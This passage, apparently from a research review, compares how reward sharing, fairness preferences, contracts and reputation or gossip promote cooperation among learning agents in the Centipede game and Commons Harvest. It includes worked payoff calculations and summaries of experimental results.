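| Several learners | Let one agent learn at a time while the others' policies stay fixed | Number of agents picking |
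| Anonymous damage | Give each agent its own colour | The rules for the beam |
| Lost experience | Keep records of well-stocked orchards and reuse them in training | Total amount of training |

Researchers could also add the same obstacles to the Centipede game by hiding the number of passes, replacing each payoff with a lottery that has the same average, or putting Take and Pass on different squares of a grid. For example, if hiding information reduced cooperation in both games, we would have better evidence that a partial view is an obstacle by itself.

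Researchers would need three training conditions for each version to separate the meanings of "harder". Training a learner alone, or with a fixed partner in the Centipede game, would test whether it can act competently. Training selfish agents together from scratch would test whether they can learn to cooperate. To test whether agents can keep cooperating, researchers could first train them on a common reward and then switch them to their own rewards, much as Yasir and colleagues did when they restored the reward for foraging.

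Removing one obstacle may not help while another remains. A wider view might not help if agents still cannot connect a bare patch with something they did 200 steps earlier, and an immediate signal might not help if they cannot see how many apples remain. The experiment should therefore remove obstacles in pairs as well as one at a time, starting with delay and partial view.

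## Which methods bring about cooperation, and do they work in both games?

Researchers have used four main methods to get agents to hold back in the Apple Picking game. They make agents share their rewards, build in a concern for how others are doing, let agents sign binding agreements, or reward a good reputation. Each method changes what an agent gains by holding back, so each could in principle work in the Centipede game too.

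Nobody appears to have trained agents on the Centipede game with any of these methods. The logical constraint described earlier ruled out Take outright, and the language models received their social preferences in a prompt. We therefore calculated the Centipede results below from the four-move example. The Apple Picking results come from experiments.

### Sharing rewards

An agent that receives part of what the others earn also bears part of any loss it causes them. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) used this idea to measure how hard it is to bring about cooperation in a game. Their measure, the self-interest level, is the largest share of its own reward each agent can keep while cooperation remains individually best. If *n* agents each keep a share *s* and divide the rest equally among the others, agent *i* ends up with

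*sR*ᵢ + (1 − *s*) × (total reward of the others) / (*n* − 1),

where *R*ᵢ is what the agent earned in the game. When *s* is 1, nobody shares. When *s* is 1/*n*, every agent gets an equal part of the total, which amounts to a common reward.

#### The Centipede game

Suppose Ann and Bob each keep three-quarters of their winnings and give the rest to the other.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
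|---|---|---|
| Ann takes at move 1 | $0.325 | $0.175 |
| Bob takes at move 2 | $0.35 | $0.65 |
| Ann takes at move 3 | $1.30 | $0.70 |
| Bob takes at move 4 | $1.40 | $2.60 |
| Nobody takes | $5.20 | $2.80 |

Bob now gains 20 cents by passing at move 4. At every earlier move, the player does slightly better by passing even if the other player takes next. Two selfish players would therefore pass throughout and collect the full $8.

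To find the largest share they could keep, we compare Bob's two choices at move 4. He passes if

1.60*s* + 6.40(1 − *s*) > 3.20*s* + 0.80(1 − *s*),

which means that *s* is below 7/9, or about 78 per cent. Because the payoffs double at every move, the same limit applies throughout the game. If *s* is above 7/9, Bob takes at move 4 and backward induction leads Ann to take at move 1. A small change in sharing can therefore move the outcome all the way from 50 cents to $8.

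The limit on *s* depends on the payoffs. The language models played a six-move game with an equal final split, in which the last player passes only if *s* is below 2/3.

#### Commons Harvest

No one can solve the orchard game by hand, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimated its self-interest level by training agents. The researchers started with one selfish agent in Commons Harvest and gradually added more. Groups of two to four kept the orchard productive in all five training runs, but groups of five to seven stripped it.

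The researchers then made the seven selfish agents share more and more of their rewards, training them for 9,000 episodes at each step. This was a demanding test because the agents had to give up a selfish policy they had already learned. The table shows the results around the point where they gave it up.

| Share each agent keeps | Group's average return | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
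| 46% | 208 | 231 |
| 33% | 295 | 171 |
| 29% | 540 | 45 |
| 25% | 510 | 48 |
| 22% | 524 | 30 |

The researchers put the self-interest level at 29 per cent or more, but below 33 per cent. The exact limits are uncertain because there were only five runs per setting. The estimate also depends on where training starts. Groups of agents that had previously only harvested alone learned to cooperate even with self-interest slightly above this range, though more slowly.

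Even when they shared, seven agents together collected less than one agent did alone in the orchard. With equal shares, all seven would have earned more if six had stayed out of the way while the seventh picked.

#### How far apart are the two games?

Agents can keep up to 78 per cent of their own reward and still cooperate in the Centipede game, but only about 30 per cent in Commons Harvest. Most of this difference comes from the number of players. An orchard agent that keeps 29 per cent divides the rest among six others, so each point another agent earns is worth 0.4 as much to it as a point of its own. If it keeps 33 per cent, the figure falls to one-third, which was not enough to produce cooperation reliably. The Centipede game requires 2/7, or about 0.29.

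Agents therefore need only a little more concern for each partner in Apple Picking. If seven agents each valued each other agent's reward at 2/7 of their own, they would keep about 37 per cent of their own rewards. This comparison is rough, because the Centipede figure is for players who reason perfectly, while the Apple Picking figure comes from the behaviour of one learning algorithm.

#### Why would a selfish agent share?

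Willis and colleagues point out that a selfish agent can have a reason to give away its reward, because doing so can change what others do and may leave the giver better off. They also allow players to transfer different amounts, and in the Centipede game a promise from Ann alone is enough to bring about cooperation. If she commits to giving Bob 30 per cent of her winnings, he gets $3.52 by passing at move 4 and $3.44 by taking. When he passes, Ann keeps $4.48 instead of the 40 cents she would get by taking on the first move.

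The promise has to be binding, because Ann would rather keep the money once Bob has passed. Willis and colleagues do not specify how players would enforce it, but suggest legal contracts or the pressure to stay trustworthy. In the orchard, all seven agents shared on the same terms. The experiment does not test whether one agent would do better by refusing to share while the other six shared.

### Building in a concern for others

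Two earlier methods build concern for others into the agents' own rewards, so no agent has to hand anything over. Both are now mostly of historical interest, but they show that the same preference can have opposite effects in the Apple Picking and Centipede games.

#### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues adapted a model of fairness that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had published in 1999. A player in this model dislikes earning less than others, which we can loosely call envy, and dislikes earning more, which we can call guilt. With *N* players, player *i* tries to maximise

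*r*ᵢ − *α* Σⱼ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) / (*N* − 1) − *β* Σⱼ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0) / (*N* − 1),

where *r*ᵢ is the player's own reward, *α* is the strength of envy and *β* is the strength of guilt. In the orchard, agents collect apples at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues had them compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade.

Envy improved results in Harvest much more than guilt did, even when only one of the five agents was envious. When all five agents had guilt instead, they did only slightly better than selfish agents.

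When a rival pulls ahead by overpicking, an envious agent fines it with the beam, and does not need to hold back more than the others itself. In the strongest setting, with *α* at 5, the envious agent loses 1.25 points for each point of a rival's lead, so it gains more by wiping out a lead of a few points than the 1 point it loses by issuing a fine. The rival loses 50 points soon after overpicking, and can connect the two far more easily than it could connect overpicking with the death of a patch much later.

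Guilt is a less useful signal than envy in the Apple Picking game, because an agent can be ahead either from overpicking or from happening to be near a dense patch, and the position of the apples changes quickly. In Cleanup, guilt worked better than envy. Guilty agents could reduce their discomfort by cleaning, which made more apples for the others, and two of the five agents became regular cleaners. Envy did not help there because a fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

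In Harvest, the agents collected many more apples, but fines destroyed a large part of the points they earned. Guilt avoids this loss, but agents with guilt are easy to exploit, and Hughes and colleagues found that it worked only when nearly all the agents had it.

In the Centipede game, envy makes cooperation harder. Bob passes at move 4 only if

*β* > 2/3 + 2*α*.

To pass at move 4, Bob needs a guilt weight above 2/3 if he feels no envy. Any envy raises that threshold, because passing leaves him $4.80 behind Ann. Fehr and Schmidt argued that most people feel envy more strongly than guilt, and no such player would pass at this move.

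Envy also means that Ann needs more confidence in Bob to pass early in the game. A selfish Ann passes at move 1 if Bob has more than one chance in seven of passing next. If she instead has an envy weight of 5 and no guilt, that chance must be above about 73 per cent. Her only way to stop Bob from getting ahead is to take first, which ends the game. In Harvest, an envious agent can fine a rival and keep playing.

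#### Social value orientation

In 2020, *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* gave agents a target for how rewards should be divided. It used social value orientation, the same kind of angle that researchers later put into the language models' prompts. An agent's reward angle at any moment is

*θ* = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward),

and the agent tries to maximise

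*r* − *w*|*θ*\* − *θ*|,

where *θ*\* is its target angle and *w* is the weight on reaching it. A target of 0° is selfish, 45° means equal rewards, and 90° means that everything should go to the others.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play HarvestPatch. In some populations all the agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average.

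| Population | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 |

The altruists at 90° produced by far the highest return, but a few of them collected most of it. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents must eat them, so a minority did the picking while most served the others. The mixed population with an average of 75° earned about a quarter less but shared it much more evenly.

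The researchers examined one mixed population in detail to see how preferences affected behaviour. Agents with higher targets were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch. They also kept further away from other agents, which spread the picking across more patches.

Agents that sought equal rewards, with a target angle of 45°, collected only 13 per cent more than selfish ones. One likely reason is that the angle measures how the agents divide the harvest but not how large it is, so five agents that ruin the orchard together can still reach their target.

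The same feature makes a 45° target useless in the four-move Centipede game. The player with the larger share always gets four times as much as the other, so the angle is about 14° for that player and 76° for the other, however the game ends. Both angles are 31° from 45°, so the penalty is the same at every ending and a 45° player would choose as a selfish player does. A player with a target of 90° would pass at move 4 if *w* were large enough to outweigh the $1.60 it costs. The language models tended to pass when given a considerate description, which is consistent with this result because they were responding to words and numbers in a prompt, not maximising this formula.

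#### What followed

The designer must choose the weights in both methods, and the best weights differ between games. Willis and colleagues make the more basic objection that building in preferences leaves the source of the extra reward unexplained, and that a self-interested agent would have no reason to adopt them. This objection matters less when one developer controls every agent. It also matters less for explaining human behaviour, one of Hughes and colleagues' aims, since many people do care about fairness.

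Later researchers looked for methods that could work between agents with different owners. Some let agents reward one another, and others added the contracts and reputations described below. Researchers still use guilt for comparison, as in the *SocialJax* experiments.

### Signing a contract

The Centipede game can represent two traders with no court to appeal to. A formal contract adds the court. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, studied contracts that move reward from one agent to another when certain things happen. (This is the published version of the study whose simplified view of Harvest came up in the last section.)

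One agent proposes a contract before play begins, and the contract takes effect only if all the others accept it. An accepted contract leaves every agent free to choose any action but changes the consequences, unlike the logical constraint in the Centipede experiment.

The simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −3. Under the contract, a defector transfers 1.5 to the other player. A lone defector then ends up with −1.5, which is worse than the −1 from cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating gives −1.5 and defecting gives −2. Cooperation is now best whatever the other player does, so two selfish players would both sign, since each gets −1 with the contract instead of −2 without it.

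#### A guarantee, and who benefits from it

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a much more general result. If agents can observe the whole state of a Markov game and one of them can propose any contract, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total. The argument has three steps:

1. The proposer chooses the plan that is best for the group and sets a fine for departing from it, large enough that no agent could gain by doing so.
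2. The proposer also asks for a signing payment that leaves each of the others exactly as well off as they would be without a contract.
3. If the others might refuse because they gain nothing, the proposer can offer them a tiny amount more. The proposer keeps nearly all of the gain, and therefore wants the total to be as large as possible.

In the four-move Centipede game, a contract with a single fine is enough to make both players pass at every move. If Bob has to pay Ann slightly more than $1.60 for taking at move 4, he passes there. Ann then passes at move 3 because she expects $6.40, Bob passes at move 2 because he expects $1.60, and Ann passes at move 1. Bob gains by signing because he would get only 10 cents without the contract.

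However, the division can be very unequal. If Ann is the proposer, she can add a signing payment of almost $1.50, leaving Bob with just over 10 cents and herself with nearly $7.90. If Bob is the proposer, he can take all but about 40 cents. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge this unfairness and suggest limiting the size of transfers, though a limit may reduce the total. Letting several agents propose contracts is not a simple remedy either, because the guarantee no longer holds.

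#### Contracts in Harvest

The Harvest contract fined agents for picking in sparse areas. An agent that ate an apple with fewer than four other apples within a radius of 5 paid an amount between 0 and 10, which the other agents divided equally. The agents had no beam.

In the last-apple example, an agent gains 1 point by eating the apple, so any fine above 1 makes leaving it the better choice, even if everyone else is about to grab it. The available fines were more than large enough to deter an agent from eating it.

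Agents struggled to learn which contract to propose. With a standard learning algorithm, they did badly in the harder versions of Harvest. An agent could not judge a contract until the others had learned how to behave under it, and early mistakes could make a good contract look bad. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split the training into two phases. The agents played under randomly chosen contracts for most of the training, and only then learned which ones to propose and accept.

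With this training, groups of four and eight agents earned more than selfish agents without contracts and did at least as well as a single program controlling every agent. With two agents, selfish training without a contract did best, because the map was large enough for them to stay out of each other's way.

The agents did much worse when they could only reward one another during play and couldn't commit to anything in advance. The Centipede game helps explain why. Ann might say she will reward Bob for passing at move 4, but once he has passed, she gains nothing by rewarding him.

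#### Who writes and enforces the contract?

In these experiments, no agent can escape a contract's terms because the program changes the rewards automatically. To enforce a contract, real traders would need a court and fishing fleets would need inspectors. Someone would also have to detect breaches. This is easy in Centipede, where Take is an unmistakable move, but in Apple Picking an inspector would have to count the neighbouring apples each time an agent eats one.

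The researchers wrote the rule about sparse areas themselves, so the agents only had to settle the size of the fine. Willis and colleagues object that contracts about particular actions become burdensome to write when there are many possible situations. Sharing a fixed part of all rewards avoids this because nobody has to define overpicking. However, a contract can let agents who follow the rule keep everything they earn, as in Harvest, where no one pays a fine unless someone breaks the rule.

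### Earning a reputation

Reputation could bring about cooperation without a central agreement if agents treated one another according to past behaviour. Researchers have tried this in Harvest in two quite different ways.

#### Information without a reward

At AI Safety Camp, Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski gave each of ten agents a public score, which any agent could see when the scored agent was in view. An agent's score fell when it picked an apple and rose when it passed one without picking it, and both changes were larger for isolated apples. In some tests the score also fell when the agent hit another with the beam.

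The scores did not change the agents' rewards. The team hoped that agents would learn for themselves to use the beam on overpickers and leave careful harvesters alone. The agents used the beam slightly less, but the scores had almost no effect on the harvest, its timing or how evenly it was divided. Overpickers did not clearly get hit more often.

Dougherty and colleagues suggest that the agents may have behaved too similarly for the scores to be informative. Agents also have little incentive to punish an overpicker, because only the punisher gives up time to do it, while everyone shares the benefit.

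#### Gossip with a reward

Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, also used ten agents in Harvest but made reputation part of what they learned to maximise. Each agent keeps an opinion of every other agent, between −1 and 1, and updates it when it sees one of the following:

- An agent that eats one of the last two apples in the observer's view gets a bad mark. One that stands next to such an apple and leaves it gets a good mark.
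- If the observer can see no apples at all, every agent in view gets a bad mark.
- An agent that fires the beam at someone with a reputation of zero or higher gets a bad mark. Firing at someone with a negative reputation carries no penalty.

The agents then gossip, which means that each one replaces its opinion with the average opinion of the agents within a certain distance. Wu and Silva compared no gossip, gossip within five squares, and gossip across the whole population. An agent's reputation *E* is the average of everyone's opinions of it over a recent period. At each step, the agent learns from

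*r* + *E*,

where *r* is its reward from apples. It also sees other agents in one of two colours, depending on its opinion of them.

Agents without reputations collected about 67 apples each at their peak, but their harvest fell to around 50 as they learned to strip the orchard. Agents with reputations collected more than 110 each, whether or not they gossiped. They also hit one another less and kept harvesting until later in the episode. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

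Wider gossip increased the harvest further and made sustainable picking more consistent between runs. It also helped agents aim the beam at those with bad reputations. But when gossip reached everyone, equality fell, possibly because an agent with a bad reputation became a target wherever it went. Local gossip kept most of the benefit without reducing equality.

Wu and Silva also tested a prisoner's dilemma in which 15 agents met in random groups of five. Agents with reputations cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, and agents without them always defected. How widely gossip spread made little difference, probably because each agent met many of the others directly.

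#### How much did gossip contribute?

The reward for reputation was very large compared with the reward for apples. An agent that collects 110 apples in 1,000 steps earns an average of 0.11 points per step, while a perfect reputation adds 1 point per step. A reputation of 0.11 is therefore worth as much as all those apples. Most of the reward available to the agents came directly from behaviour that counted as good under the rules.

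In the prisoner's dilemma, too, steady cooperation earns an agent more when the others cooperate. Defecting always gains it 1 point per round, but the difference between the best and worst reputation is worth 2.

The comparison with agents that had no reputations therefore does not isolate the effect of information. The differences between the three levels of gossip are better evidence of that effect, and they are much smaller than the difference between having reputations and not having them. Even the agents that did not gossip received a reward based on the whole population's opinions, so their reputations were never fully private.

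Dougherty and colleagues' result also suggests this, since visible scores had little effect without a reward. But the two projects also differed in their scoring rules and training, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to the reward. A more direct test would run Wu and Silva's agents with the same opinions and gossip but no reward for *E*. Another could keep the reward and hide the opinions.

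#### Reputation in the Centipede game

Reputation can help when people play the Centipede game repeatedly with different partners, but not in a single anonymous game, where nobody will find out what a player did. Suppose Bob always moves second, and his partners always pass if he has never taken, but take at move 1 if he has. He gets $1.60 in every game if he always passes at move 4, whereas taking there gets him $3.20 once and 10 cents in each later game.

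Taking therefore gains Bob $1.60 now and costs him $1.50 in every game that follows. Passing is better if the chance of another game after each one is above about 52 per cent. He needs no added reward for passing, because future partners already reward him for it by how they respond.

Judging a player's record is easier in the Centipede game than in the Apple Picking game. In Apple Picking, Wu and Silva's first rule could reward an agent for standing beside an apple it would not have eaten anyway, and their second rule can give an agent a bad record for walking through an area that others stripped.

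Selfish agents might also lie. An agent that competed for apples could gain by ruining a careful rival's reputation and then using the beam on that rival without penalty. To study how gossip spreads, Wu and Silva fixed the rules and assumed that agents always report their real opinions. They name false or noisy gossip as a subject for later work. Averaging many opinions would weaken a single lie, but it would do little against a group of agents that agreed to tell the same lie.
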